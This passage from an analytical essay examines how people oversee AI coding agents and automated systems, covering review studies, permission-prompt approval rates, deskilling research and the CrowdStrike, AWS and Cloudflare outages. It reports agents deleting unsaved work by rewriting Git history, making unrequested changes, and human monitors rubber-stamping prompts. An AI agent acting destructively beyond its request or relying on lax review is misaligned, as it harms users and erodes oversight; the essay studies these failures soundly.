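An experimenter can get around this problem by planting errors and counting how many people find them. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues did this in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) with 36 programmers who used an AI coding agent. Each did six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an error that the automatic checks caught in two, and had an error that the checks missed in two. The instructions said the checks covered only basic functionality.

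The programmers fixed 28 of the 71 hidden errors for which there were usable results, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the error, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at four or five out of five. A manager would therefore have learned little by asking them which work needed a second look.

Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden errors and beginners fixed 17%, but frequent use of AI agents did not help. As a group, the programmers fixed 28% of the hidden errors in the first half of the session and 51% in the second, after the researchers had shown them how their first three solutions had done. It's hard to say how much of the improvement came from the feedback and how much from practice.

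Programmers found a hidden error in 12 of 24 cases when the task came straight after one with a visible failure, but in only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The size of the drop is uncertain because the numbers are small and the experiment wasn't mainly designed to make this comparison. If the estimate is roughly right, seeing a failure makes people more careful for only a few minutes.

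The programmers spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden error and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Part of that difference is the time spent fixing the error after finding it. But when they fixed the error, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing (62%, against 43%), presumably because they were reading and thinking. A company that measures its reviewers by clicks, comments and closed items would be counting the wrong thing, and a 3.6-minute limit would cut into the pauses that seem to matter.

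The participants were programmers in a laboratory, not SOC analysts, and no network was at risk. Four of their six tasks contained errors. Frequent failures seem to keep people alert, so the 39% figure may overstate how well reviewers do when their agents rarely fail.

### Approving what coding agents do

Many programmers outside the laboratory say they can't keep up with coding agents. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports an August and September 2026 survey of 203 developers who use these agents. Of the 202 who answered the question, 140 (69%) agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code the agents produce. Half said they sometimes approve code they don't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

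Reviewing an agent's code also doesn't show everything the agent did. While writing it, the agent may run commands, open files that contain passwords or send data to an outside service, and the finished code may show none of this. Many agents therefore ask for permission first. Wu and colleagues found that 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 20% kept or examined a log of what their agents did.

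Knowing about the risks did not seem to help either. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or bad practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could otherwise have explained it, since people who use agents more may both hear more stories and approve more prompts.

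All of this is self-reported, and the sample isn't representative. The researchers discarded almost two-thirds of 583 submissions, many because respondents finished suspiciously fast. They also point out that approving a familiar, low-risk command without checking it closely can be reasonable, as it would be under the checking rule.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) describes what developers do when they can't read everything. It draws on interviews in the summer of 2025 with 17 experienced users of coding agents, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers rarely watched an agent while it was working. Before it started, they restricted what it could do, agreed on a plan with it and broke the task into small pieces, and they reviewed the result afterwards.

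Developers took shortcuts in that review, treating the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done and passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Dissanayake's hidden errors were in code that had passed its checks. Repairs made review harder, because an agent asked to fix one problem might also change other parts of the code, and the developer then had to read everything again. One developer still read and approved every line of serious work, because colleagues relied on him to know exactly how the code behaved. The same study found developers who gave their agents free rein on prototypes, which is a sensible way to find time for more important code, as long as nobody later turns the prototype into a product.

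Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, has published figures on how people respond to its permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that users accepted 93% of them, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. Users reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes, so they evidently don't approve everything by reflex. (Rejecting a plan may just mean preferring a different design, though, not spotting a danger.)

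Many users also choose to see fewer prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and almost half of active command-line users have written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt.

An approval rate of 97% has the same weakness as a reuse rate of 91%, because nearly all the commands may have deserved approval. So Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent in a test environment. Once in each session, Anthropic replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

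If reviewers with 3.6 minutes did no better than these testers, the company with four reviewers would be better off checking a quarter of its changes properly. But a permission prompt differs from a code change, and the test may understate how careful people are, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing of their own to lose. The people who reached 50 prompts may also have clicked fastest from the start, which would make the decline look steeper than it was for any one person.

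Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It was arguing for a mode in which a classifier, a second AI model, approves or blocks actions in the user's place, and it reports that this classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was more cautious in an earlier article, which reported that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. It said there that switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully. The figures support the claim that a classifier does better than a person who clicks through prompts, but not that it does better than a person who reads them.

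### When waiting for a person lets the attack succeed

The best argument against adding reviewers or making fewer changes is that attackers don't wait for reviews. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, argues that a defence can go no faster than the person making the decision, however much AI speeds up the earlier steps, while an attacker who leaves the decision to a machine has no such limit. The piece cites an industry tracker of the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack that uses it. According to the tracker, that time fell below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026. Its projection for 2028 is one minute, though that is an extrapolation of a short trend.

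The evidence above also supports the piece's further argument that if reviewers approve almost everything, review slows the company down without making it safer. Its example is a Microsoft programme, reported by ProPublica in 2025, in which engineers in China maintained US government cloud systems and Americans with less technical skill entered the changes for them, often without understanding them. More time would not have helped the Americans much, so a shortage of time is not the only reason review becomes a formality.

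Whether speed should win depends on the action. Let q be the chance that an alert is real, and D the damage the attack does while the software waits for a person. Let F be the cost of acting on a false alarm, and r the share of those mistaken actions that the person would stop. If we ignore the cases where she wrongly stops a justified action, the software should act at once when

q × D > r × (1 − q) × F.

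Suppose a rule isolates a laptop, and the employee loses half an hour if the alarm is false. With the filter from the earlier examples, one alert in 101 is real. If the analyst stops every mistaken isolation, the software should wait for her unless a real attack would do more than 50 hours' worth of damage in the meantime. If she stops only 13.6% of them, like Anthropic's testers, the threshold falls to about seven hours, because there is less reason to wait for a reviewer who catches fewer mistakes. For a kind of alert that is real half the time, half an hour's worth of damage is enough to justify acting immediately, even if the analyst is perfect.

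Now suppose the action is wiping a server, and a mistaken wipe would cost 2,000 hours of work. Even with an alert that is right half the time and an analyst who stops only 13.6% of the mistakes, acting at once is better only if the attack would do more than 272 hours of damage during the wait. A hurried approval isn't much protection here either, so the company should make sure that someone checks properly, or not give the software the power to wipe servers.

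When an alert is fairly reliable, speed is therefore a strong argument for automating responses that are easy to undo and affect little else, such as isolating one laptop, blocking an address or ending a login session. The Cipher Brief makes a similar distinction between reversible and irreversible actions, and between contained and uncontained ones. The Army also cited speed to justify automatic fire against ballistic missiles, and that argument was stronger for missiles than for aircraft.

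Patches are a harder case. If attackers need a day to exploit a newly disclosed flaw, a 15-minute review takes about 1% of that time, which is an acceptable delay. Putting the patch at the back of a queue that takes 16 working days to clear is not. Moving urgent patches to the front would solve most of the problem without removing the reviewer. That stops working if the time to exploit really does fall to a minute. Even then, it isn't obvious that the company should skip the review, because a faulty patch that goes to every machine at once can do as much damage as an attack.

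For most of the 400 changes in the opening example, the company is not racing an attacker. An attacker gains nothing if a new feature goes out tomorrow instead of today, or if a harmless alert stays open for another hour. Software that closes alerts without review saves labour, which may be a good enough reason to use it, but a company that cites only speed has not justified using it.

Even easily reversed actions can do serious damage in bulk. If an attacker learns that a certain pattern makes the software isolate a machine, he can produce it on 5,000 laptops at once and make the SOC shut down the company. An analyst can reverse one isolation in a minute, but reversing 5,000 at that rate would take about 83 hours.

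## How operators lose skill and knowledge of their own systems

Suppose a company gives an analyst enough time, a full hour, to investigate an alert about a program on the backup server that copies files to an outside address every night. An intruder put the program there, but she closes the alert as harmless. Perhaps she could have recognised this kind of theft five years ago, before software took over such investigations, and has since lost the skill. Perhaps she joined after the software arrived and never learned to recognise it. Or she may be an excellent investigator who doesn't know that this company's real backups go to a different address.

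People tend to use "deskilling" for three different problems: skills that have faded, skills that were never learned, and missing knowledge of a particular system. The excellent investigator has only the third problem. Practice may restore a faded skill, and someone who never learned the skill needs teaching, but neither will show the investigator where the backups go. Most of the evidence comes from medicine and programming, and a study that shows one of these problems may be weak evidence of the others.

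### Skills that fade

To show that a skill has faded, researchers have to measure how well people work without an automated aid before and after a period of using it. They can do this for colonoscopy because clinics record what their doctors find. The doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems draw a box on the video around anything that looks like a growth.

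Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that the 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. According to Fortune (2025), the result surprised Romańczyk, who suspected that over-reliance on AI explained part of it.

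Nobody assigned patients or doctors at random, though, so the drop may have another cause. *Augmentation or erosion?* lists trends over time, the season and changes in the mix of patients as possible causes. The mix of patients is a particular worry because, after AI was introduced, doctors used it in only some examinations. If the examinations without AI went to patients who were less likely to have growths, the detection rate would have fallen without any loss of skill. The drop remained when the researchers adjusted for other factors, but they could adjust only for those in the records.

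Three months also seems a short time for an experienced doctor to lose an ability. She may instead have changed how she searches. If she has got used to waiting for the AI's box, she may search less thoroughly on a day without it, and return to her old habits once the AI is permanently removed. That would still harm the patients she sees in the meantime.

A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Mori also worked on the Polish study, so the two studies don't come from rival groups. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

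| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced (100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's detection rate changed significantly between the first phase and the last. Six of the 13 doctors did worse at the end than at the start, five did better and two stayed the same, which is roughly what chance would produce. Pedersen and colleagues suggest the loss in Poland may have been temporary.

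The trial can't rule out a smaller lasting loss. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors extends down to a detection rate of about 23%, and three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The experienced doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it. They may have paid it little attention, in which case we would not expect their own skill to fade.

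In a third study, by Okumura and colleagues, doctors' detection rates without AI did not fall in the three years after its introduction. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, called this a reassuring signal. But Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors also improve with ordinary experience over three years, and that improvement could hide a loss of skill.

Some evidence suggests that experts who regularly use an aid do worse without it, but there is little evidence that the decline lasts. However, the colonoscopy studies test a mild form of automation. A doctor using AI still inspects the whole bowel, so she keeps practising, whereas an analyst whose filter closes 99% of alerts before she sees them gets no practice on those alerts. Bainbridge warned that experts who only watch a system can become beginners again, and the colonoscopy studies do not test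 this.

### Skills that people never learn

Someone who has used an aid from the start has no earlier unaided performance to compare with, so researchers teach two groups the same material, give only one group the aid, and test both without it.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio and were told to work as fast as they could. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

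The programmers who had worked without AI scored 4.15 points higher on the 27-point quiz, about 15% of the marks, although the paper gives the gap as 17%. The AI did not save a significant amount of time on average, but everyone who had it finished both tasks, while four of the 26 programmers without it ran out of time.

The gap was widest on questions about debugging. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the programmers without AI ran into more errors (a median of three, compared with one for those with AI) and had to work out the causes themselves. If they are right, beginners who use a tool that prevents their mistakes also lose the practice that would prepare them to catch the tool's mistakes.

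More than half of the participants in this experiment had been coding for at least seven years, and the group without AI did better at every level of experience. A senior analyst who learns a new cloud system through an AI agent may therefore learn as little about it as a new recruit would. Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work, nevertheless describes the participants as mostly junior. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* uses its title word for novices who never become good, and presents the experiment as the strongest evidence of it.

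Some of the programmers who had access to the AI still learned a fair amount. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and grouped most of these programmers by how they had used the AI.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
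| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write the rest | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Asked it again and again to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The people who asked the AI only about concepts took no longer than the group without AI, which took about 23 minutes. Having the AI write everything saved three or four minutes. People who typed out the AI's code by hand scored about the same as those who pasted it, which suggests that thinking about the code matters more than typing it.

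These groups are tiny, and people chose their own way of working. The four who kept asking for fixes may have been struggling from the start, and the two who scored 86% may have been more curious. The table therefore doesn't prove that switching to a better habit would help a person learn more.

The participants also had little reason to learn Trio, since they were in a hurry, received a flat fee, and didn't need it for a job. A test at the end of an hour also can't show what someone would know after a year of work. But a larger trial, in which participants had a stronger reason to learn, had a similar result. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, a 2026 paper, describes an experiment with about a thousand high-school mathematics students. Those who could use a tutor based on GPT-4 did 48% better on practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam that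 they took without the tutor.

*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), however, reports that doctors who had learned colonoscopy with AI had better quality measures in their later colonoscopies than doctors who had learned it conventionally. This is weak evidence, because the study was retrospective and included only six doctors. A plausible reason for the difference is that the AI corrects trainees' own attempts by drawing a box around growths they have overlooked, whereas trainees who are given a finished program don't have to make an attempt.

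Security tools could show a junior analyst their verdict on an alert either before or after she investigates it. Seeing it afterwards lets her correct her own judgment, but if she sees it first, she may never form one.

### Code that its owner doesn't know

An operator can keep all her skills and still not know the system she runs. This was true of many of the pilots Sarter and Woods tested.

Programmers used to learn much of what they knew about their systems as a by-product of writing them. Someone who has spent a week writing a program knows roughly what is in it and why. If an agent writes the program, the programmer has to learn this some other way.

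In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) measured how much people learn about the programs they build with AI help. They asked 54 computer science students to build a web page for a variant of tic-tac-toe. Half had an agent that edited their files directly. The others had a chatbot that gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Each student then took an unannounced test of 12 questions about their own program, such as which functions it contained and what would happen if a certain line changed.

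The students with the agent built better pages in less time, but their understanding of those pages was more than 0.8 standard deviations lower, which researchers usually call a large effect. All the students then had to add features with only the chatbot to help. Those who had used the agent started from better code but did not do much better, and they did worse once the researchers adjusted for the quality of the first version.

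Students with more background knowledge understood their programs better, whether they used the chatbot or the agent. They also built better pages with the chatbot, but with the agent, less knowledgeable students built equally good pages. A manager who looks only at finished work would therefore have trouble telling who understands it.

The students with the agent could review each edit before accepting it, and those who took more care understood more. Seven students who accepted changes file by file answered 78% of the questions correctly, compared with 62% for six who accepted edits by typing the next request. The careful students had also scored higher on a background quiz, so care may not explain the whole difference. They still scored below the chatbot group's average, which suggests that reading an agent's changes does not fully replace writing code.

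The agent's users knew they understood less but preferred the agent anyway. One rarely reviewed its work, even though they expected this to be harmful in the long run.

Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, gave 55 first-year students three short problems in the programming language C. One group could use ChatGPT, and the other could use an ordinary web search with the AI features switched off. The ChatGPT group scored 89% on the problems, and the search group scored 69%. The researchers then asked the students to recall a line of code from their own answers. In the ChatGPT group, 14 of 29 students (48%) recalled one accurately, compared with 22 of 26 (85%) in the search group. Two days later, the figures were 45% for the ChatGPT group and 65% for the search group.

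Someone who can't remember a single line of a program she has just handed in is unlikely to notice next month that a line has changed, even though she doesn't need to be able to recite the code. The recall question was only one of ten, and the researchers did no statistical test on it. On all ten questions together, which covered both general concepts and details of the students' own answers, the ChatGPT group scored 41% and the others 53%. After two days the scores were 39% and 52%.

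The gap therefore existed from the start and hardly grew, which means the students with ChatGPT learned less but forgot no faster. They may have learned less because they spent 16 minutes on the problems, while the others spent 24. A refresher course would not fix this, because it can only restore knowledge that a person once had.

All of these participants were students working on small programs. A professional who works on a system for years has many more chances to learn it, but she also has to maintain it. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (Burelli, Calefato et al., 2026) cites a study by Sankaranarayanan in which people built software with AI and later had to maintain it without AI. Those with unrestricted AI were at first just as productive as those whose AI use came with learning support, but 77% of them failed in the maintenance tasks,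 compared with 39% of those with learning support. The paper also describes the underlying problem, called "cognitive debt", which builds up when developers produce code faster than they can understand it.

Developers also learn about a system from each other. Mali, Leinonen and Edwards (2026), in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience*, asked 48 people, most of them software engineers, to compare programming with and without AI. Participants reported that with AI they talked less with colleagues about technical problems, used debuggers less and felt less in control of the code. These are impressions from a small group of volunteers. If they are accurate, a team may lose system knowledge faster than tests of individuals suggest, because the colleagues people used to ask for help would also know less about the system.

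Operators' knowledge of a system also goes out of date as the system changes, even if they forget nothing. At the company that makes 400 changes a day, an analyst who takes two weeks off comes back to 4,000 changes she hasn't seen, so her idea of what is normal may be wrong even though her skills are fine.

### What security staff say about their own skills

Junior SOC analysts traditionally learn by handling the same kinds of phishing email and malware dozens of times. This repetitive work teaches them general skills and what is normal at their company, but it is also the work that companies most want to automate.

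In 2026, Swimlane, which sells automation software to SOCs, surveyed 500 security operations staff at organisations that already used AI. According to Help Net Security's *Many expect AI in the SOC to make entry jobs harder*, almost nine in ten said AI had made their work more satisfying, but about a quarter said it had held back their ability to build security skills. That quarter was about as satisfied as those who said AI had helped them learn (91% against 92%), so a company that tracks only job satisfaction would not notice the problem.

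More than nine in ten respondents were confident that they could catch an incorrect or incomplete recommendation from the AI. Their confidence is weak evidence of how many they do catch, because analysts can't remember errors they never noticed. In Dissanayake's experiment, programmers who had overlooked a hidden error were usually just as sure that their code was right. The respondents seem to have doubts too, since their most common worry about expanding AI use was that analysts would rely on it too heavily.

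A survey like this can show what people feel, what they expect and where they disagree. For example, three-quarters of the leaders said their organisation used AI extensively across several security functions, but only about half of the practitioners said the same, although the two groups came from different organisations. The survey can't show whether anyone's skill has changed, because it didn't test anyone and asked each person only once. Even the quarter who feel held back may be overestimating or underestimating the effect. Swimlane has a commercial interest in satisfied users, which is a reason to give the unflattering answers slightly more weight.

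Measuring skill in a SOC would take something like the Norwegian trial. Researchers would have the same analysts investigate comparable cases without AI before the SOC automates its triage and at intervals afterwards. They would also test some new recruits. To tell a loss of skill from a loss of system knowledge, they would need to use both a generic test network and the analysts' own. The SOC research by Tilbury and Flowerday and by Banstola and colleagues instead covers what analysts prefer and what they do with an AI's drafts. For now, the case that automation erodes analysts' skills rests mostly on studies of doctors and programmers.

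### Is an AI agent just another compiler?

One student in Balepur's experiment asked why they should learn all this if the AI could build the page. The history of programming offers a respectable argument for that view. Early programmers wrote the processor's instructions themselves, until compilers began producing those instructions from programs that people can read. Most programmers today couldn't read a compiler's output, and hardly anyone thinks less of them for it. If AI agents are the next step in that progression, the quizzes above measure skills that people will soon no longer need.

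Some of those skills are probably becoming obsolete. Shen and Tamkin expect that remembering the exact syntax of a function will matter less, and they left code-writing questions out of their quiz. But programmers had good reasons to stop reading compiler output, and those reasons may not apply to the output of agents.

A programming language's definition specifies what a given program must do, so if the compiled version does something else, anyone can show that the compiler is wrong. A request in English has no such definition. "Add a reset button" doesn't specify whether the button should also erase the players' scores, so the agent has to choose, and its choice may surprise the person who asked. In Balepur's experiment, one agent added styling that the task didn't call for, and a student complained that agents changed things in unexpected places.

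Compilers are also repeatable. The same program, compiler and settings normally give the same result, so an engineer can reproduce a fault and track it down. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026), a review of programming in which people run the AI's code without reading it, cites a description of this practice as a shift from deterministic instruction to probabilistic inference. An agent may write a different program each time it gets the same request. Removing the randomness would not help much, because a small change in the request's wording could still change unrelated parts of the program.

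A popular compiler handles so many programs that its users run into its faults, and when the maker fixes one, everybody benefits. Makers of popular agents can also learn from mistakes that many users encounter. But if an agent makes an unusual mistake in one company's backup script, that mistake may exist nowhere else, so no other customer would report it.

The most important difference between coding agents and compilers is that people usually keep the code an agent produces and start the next change from it, not from the original request. A programmer who wants to change a compiled program edits the source code and compiles it again, so she doesn't need to understand the processor's instructions. Agent-written code is read by reviewers, run by tests and searched for holes by attackers. The developer no longer writes this code but is still responsible for it, and the 77% failure rate in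 Sankaranarayanan's maintenance tasks shows how often maintenance can fail as a result.

The agent can often do the maintenance as well, and as agents improve, people will need to repair code by hand less often. But an operator may also have to decide whether the agent has made a mistake or an attacker has manipulated it, and she can't settle that by asking the same agent. A second, independent system could help if it doesn't make the same mistakes. Compilers have this problem too. Someone who tampers with a compiler can make it insert code that appears nowhere in the original program, so even a programmer who never reads the compiler's output needs to know where it came from.

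For some tasks, a company can give an agent's work the properties that make compilers trustworthy. Suppose an agent converts 500 firewall rules, which determine what traffic may enter a network, into the format of a new product. If a separate program can prove that the old and new rules allow and block exactly the same traffic, nobody needs to read the new ones, and it does little harm if the staff forget how to write them. But the only way to check an agent's verdict that an alert is harmless is to investigate the alert, so the SOC still needs someone who knows how to do that and where the backups go.

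## How automated pipelines change systems without anyone noticing

An analyst can know where her company's backups go on Monday and be wrong on Tuesday because a pipeline changed the destination overnight. An attacker who tampered with the pipeline could cause this, but it also happens when no one intends harm.

Suppose the pipeline has switched the nightly backups to a new storage company. The next morning, the analyst gets an alert about the unfamiliar destination. Whether she can make sense of it depends on the records of the change, which can be inadequate in four ways.

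### Four ways to miss a change

When the pipeline replaced the old address with the new one, it may have kept no record of the old one. AI agents can also destroy a record that already exists. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, collected 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something a coding agent had done. In one example, an agent rewrote the history in Git, the program most developers use to record changes to their code, and deleted work that the developer had not yet saved there. Damage that hard to reverse occurred in only 11 of the episodes.

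A change can also be recorded in a log that nobody reads. In the most extreme account in their review, Michels and colleagues describe a developer who ran about a hundred agents at once on one program without reading their code or following their individual tasks. They also cite measurements from teams whose code-review time rose by 441%. Those teams may have been reading more, or their changes may have waited longer for review.

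The analyst may also read an accurate record without understanding it. If the entry gives the new destination as a numeric address, she may not realise that it is outside the company. Programmers sometimes had this problem with hidden errors in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds that it should have subtracted from a customer's charges, so a test with one charge and an equal refund would give the wrong total. In 35 of the 71 hidden-error tasks, programmers produced evidence that exposed the error, but in five of those they did not recognise it. In the other 36 they produced no such evidence, so failing to look in the right place was a bigger problem than misreading what they saw.

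Finally, the record may be wrong. If the entry wrongly describes the change as a routine update to the backup settings, the analyst has less reason to look further than if there were no entry. Programs rely on records too. In July 2024, a wrong number in one record crashed Windows computers that ran a popular security product.

### CrowdStrike's twenty-first value

CrowdStrike makes a sensor much like the one on the laptop in the first example. The company's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that customers received changes to the sensor by two routes. New versions went through automated and manual tests, then went to CrowdStrike's own computers, then to early adopters, and then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind.

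CrowdStrike sent detection content, the data that specifies which behaviour the installed sensor should look for, from the cloud so that it could respond to new attacks without releasing a new version of the sensor. Customers who held back new sensor versions could therefore still receive the latest content. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that content updates had not gone through the same internal tests and reviews as software updates. Although the content is configuration data rather than code, as CrowdStrike points out, a faulty data file can still crash a program.

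CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to version 7.11 of the sensor, released in February. This version could use a new type of detection rule for attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to communicate. A definitions file listed 21 values that such a rule could examine, but the sensor's code supplied only 20.

The mistake did no harm as long as every rule accepted any 21st value, because the sensor then didn't need to read it. This was true of the rules in CrowdStrike's 12 automated test cases and of the first four rules it sent to customers, in March and April.

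At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out two more rules, one of which required a specific match for the 21st value. A validation program had checked both rules against the definitions file, which listed 21 values, and passed them. On customers' machines, the sensor looked for a 21st value in a list of 20 and read memory beyond the end of the list. The sensor works inside the core of Windows, so the error crashed the whole computer.

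CrowdStrike says it released the rules because of the tests in March, its trust in the validation program, and the success of four earlier rules. Under Laplace's rule of succession, four successes in a row still leave a one-in-six chance that the next attempt fails. These four were even weaker evidence than that, because none of them had used the missing value.

For almost five months, anyone at CrowdStrike could have found the mismatch by comparing the definitions file with the code. Customers had no way to do so, and the company did not promise them release notes for content updates, or a choice of when and where to install them, until after the crash.

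CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty content after 78 minutes. It doesn't say how long the diagnosis took, but that same day its engineers wrote a check for the number of values, so they must have understood the mismatch by then. Recovery was slower, reaching about 99% of the Windows sensors on 29 July. CrowdStrike then made its build tools count the values, stopped the sensor from reading past the end of the list, and required a test with a specific value in every field. It also began to release content in stages, as it already did with the sensor.

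### The address record that no person deleted

In October 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computers and online services, had an outage that began with a change no person had decided to make, unlike the faulty rules that CrowdStrike's staff decided to send.

The disruption started in DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services use. To reach DynamoDB, a program looks up the service's numeric address in the Domain Name System (DNS). AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that DynamoDB maintains hundreds of thousands of DNS records in each region, and that software updates them constantly as equipment fails or the company adds capacity. A program called the Planner makes plans for where to send traffic, and three copies of another program, the Enactor, put them into effect. The three Enactors work independently so that if one fails, the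 others can continue.

Late in the evening of 19 October, two of the Enactors interfered with each other in the company's Northern Virginia region.

1. One Enactor confirmed that its plan was newer than the one in force and began to apply it, but it ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and another Enactor quickly applied one of them everywhere.
3. The delayed Enactor finally reached DynamoDB's main address and replaced the newer plan with its old one. It had checked the plan's age only once, at the start.
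4. The other Enactor began its usual clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied. It deleted the old plan, which was now in force, and all the addresses disappeared with it.

Programs could no longer find DynamoDB. The deletion also left the records in an inconsistent state that prevented every Enactor from applying another plan, so people had to repair the damage manually.

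An engineer reviewing her colleagues' changes from that evening would not have found the cause. She could have seen that the address record was empty, but to learn why, she would have had to reconstruct the order in which two programs had acted. Each had followed its own rules, so there may have been no error message marking the moment when the old plan replaced the new one.

AWS's engineers traced the problem to DynamoDB's DNS records in 50 minutes and restored the records after two hours and 37 minutes, but the whole disruption lasted more than 14 hours. The system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost its hold on many of them, and when DynamoDB returned, it tried to reclaim them all. It had so many to reclaim that the attempts timed out and were queued again. The engineers had to take over without an established recovery procedure, the kind of situation Bainbridge had warned about,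 and they tried several remedies before they slowed the incoming work and restarted part of the system.

For almost three hours, customers could not open support cases either. The support site could bypass a failed component, but this one was returning wrong responses instead of none, so the bypass did not activate.

AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide. It said it would fix their timing fault and add protections against incorrect plans before switching them back on.

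### An outage that looked like an attack

A month later, Cloudflare's engineers had to find a change their own colleagues had made, and it took them longer. Cloudflare carries traffic for other companies' websites and filters out attacks. One of its systems scores how likely each request is to come from a bot, meaning a program rather than a person. The scoring model uses a file that lists the traits to consider. Software rebuilds this file from a database every five minutes and sends it to the whole network, because attackers change their methods quickly.

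According to Cloudflare (2025), its engineers changed the permissions on that database at 11:05 UTC on 18 November to get finer control over who could use which data. But the query that built the file listed every column in a table with a certain name, without specifying the database. Once the query's account could see the same table in a second database, the query returned duplicates.

The file normally had about 60 traits, and the software that handled web traffic accepted no more than 200. The new file exceeded that limit, the software had no way to deal with it, and websites began to show error pages. (Cloudflare describes the file as having doubled, but going from 60 traits to more than 200 means that it more than tripled.)

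Cloudflare was introducing the new permissions gradually, one part of the database at a time, which normally makes a mistake easier to contain. Because the rollout was incomplete, each rebuild produced a good or bad file depending on which part of the database answered the query. Each file went to the whole network at once, so the network failed, recovered and failed again.

That looked more like an attack than an internal fault. By coincidence, Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's equipment, also went down, and some engineers thought someone was attacking both. There had also been a recent series of very large attacks that flooded networks with traffic.

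The first errors appeared at 11:28, and an automated test detected them three minutes later. The engineers first investigated a storage service that seemed slow. They were not confident that the bot file was the cause until 13:37, more than two hours after the first errors. By 14:30 they had replaced it with an older file and most traffic was flowing again.

Cloudflare made the permission change openly, and its timeline gives the time to the minute. But to recognize the change's importance, an engineer had to know both that it had just gone out and that the bot system's query depended on what its account could see. In a large company, there may easily be no one who knows both.

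ThousandEyes (2025), an internet monitoring service, saw errors that pointed to servers failing to process requests rather than to problems with network connections. That is evidence against the simplest kind of flood attack, which blocks connections, but an attack can also overload servers until they return errors. ThousandEyes also published this version of its analysis after Cloudflare had explained the cause, which made the errors easier to interpret.

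Some customers got no error pages because they were still on an older version of the traffic software, which kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero. Those who had set Cloudflare to block bots would have turned away many real visitors, and a dashboard that counted only errors would have shown nothing wrong. For security work, this quiet failure is more worrying than the visible one. Companies publish accounts of changes that take down websites, so these accounts are a poor guide to how often a change disables a protection without anyone noticing.

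Cloudflare (2026) traces this outage, and another on 5 December, to a gap much like CrowdStrike's. New software had to pass through several stages before reaching all customers, but configuration reached the whole network within seconds. The company has since built a system that releases configuration in stages, and its software now keeps the last good file if it can't read a new one. Cloudflare also enforces a company-wide log of changes.

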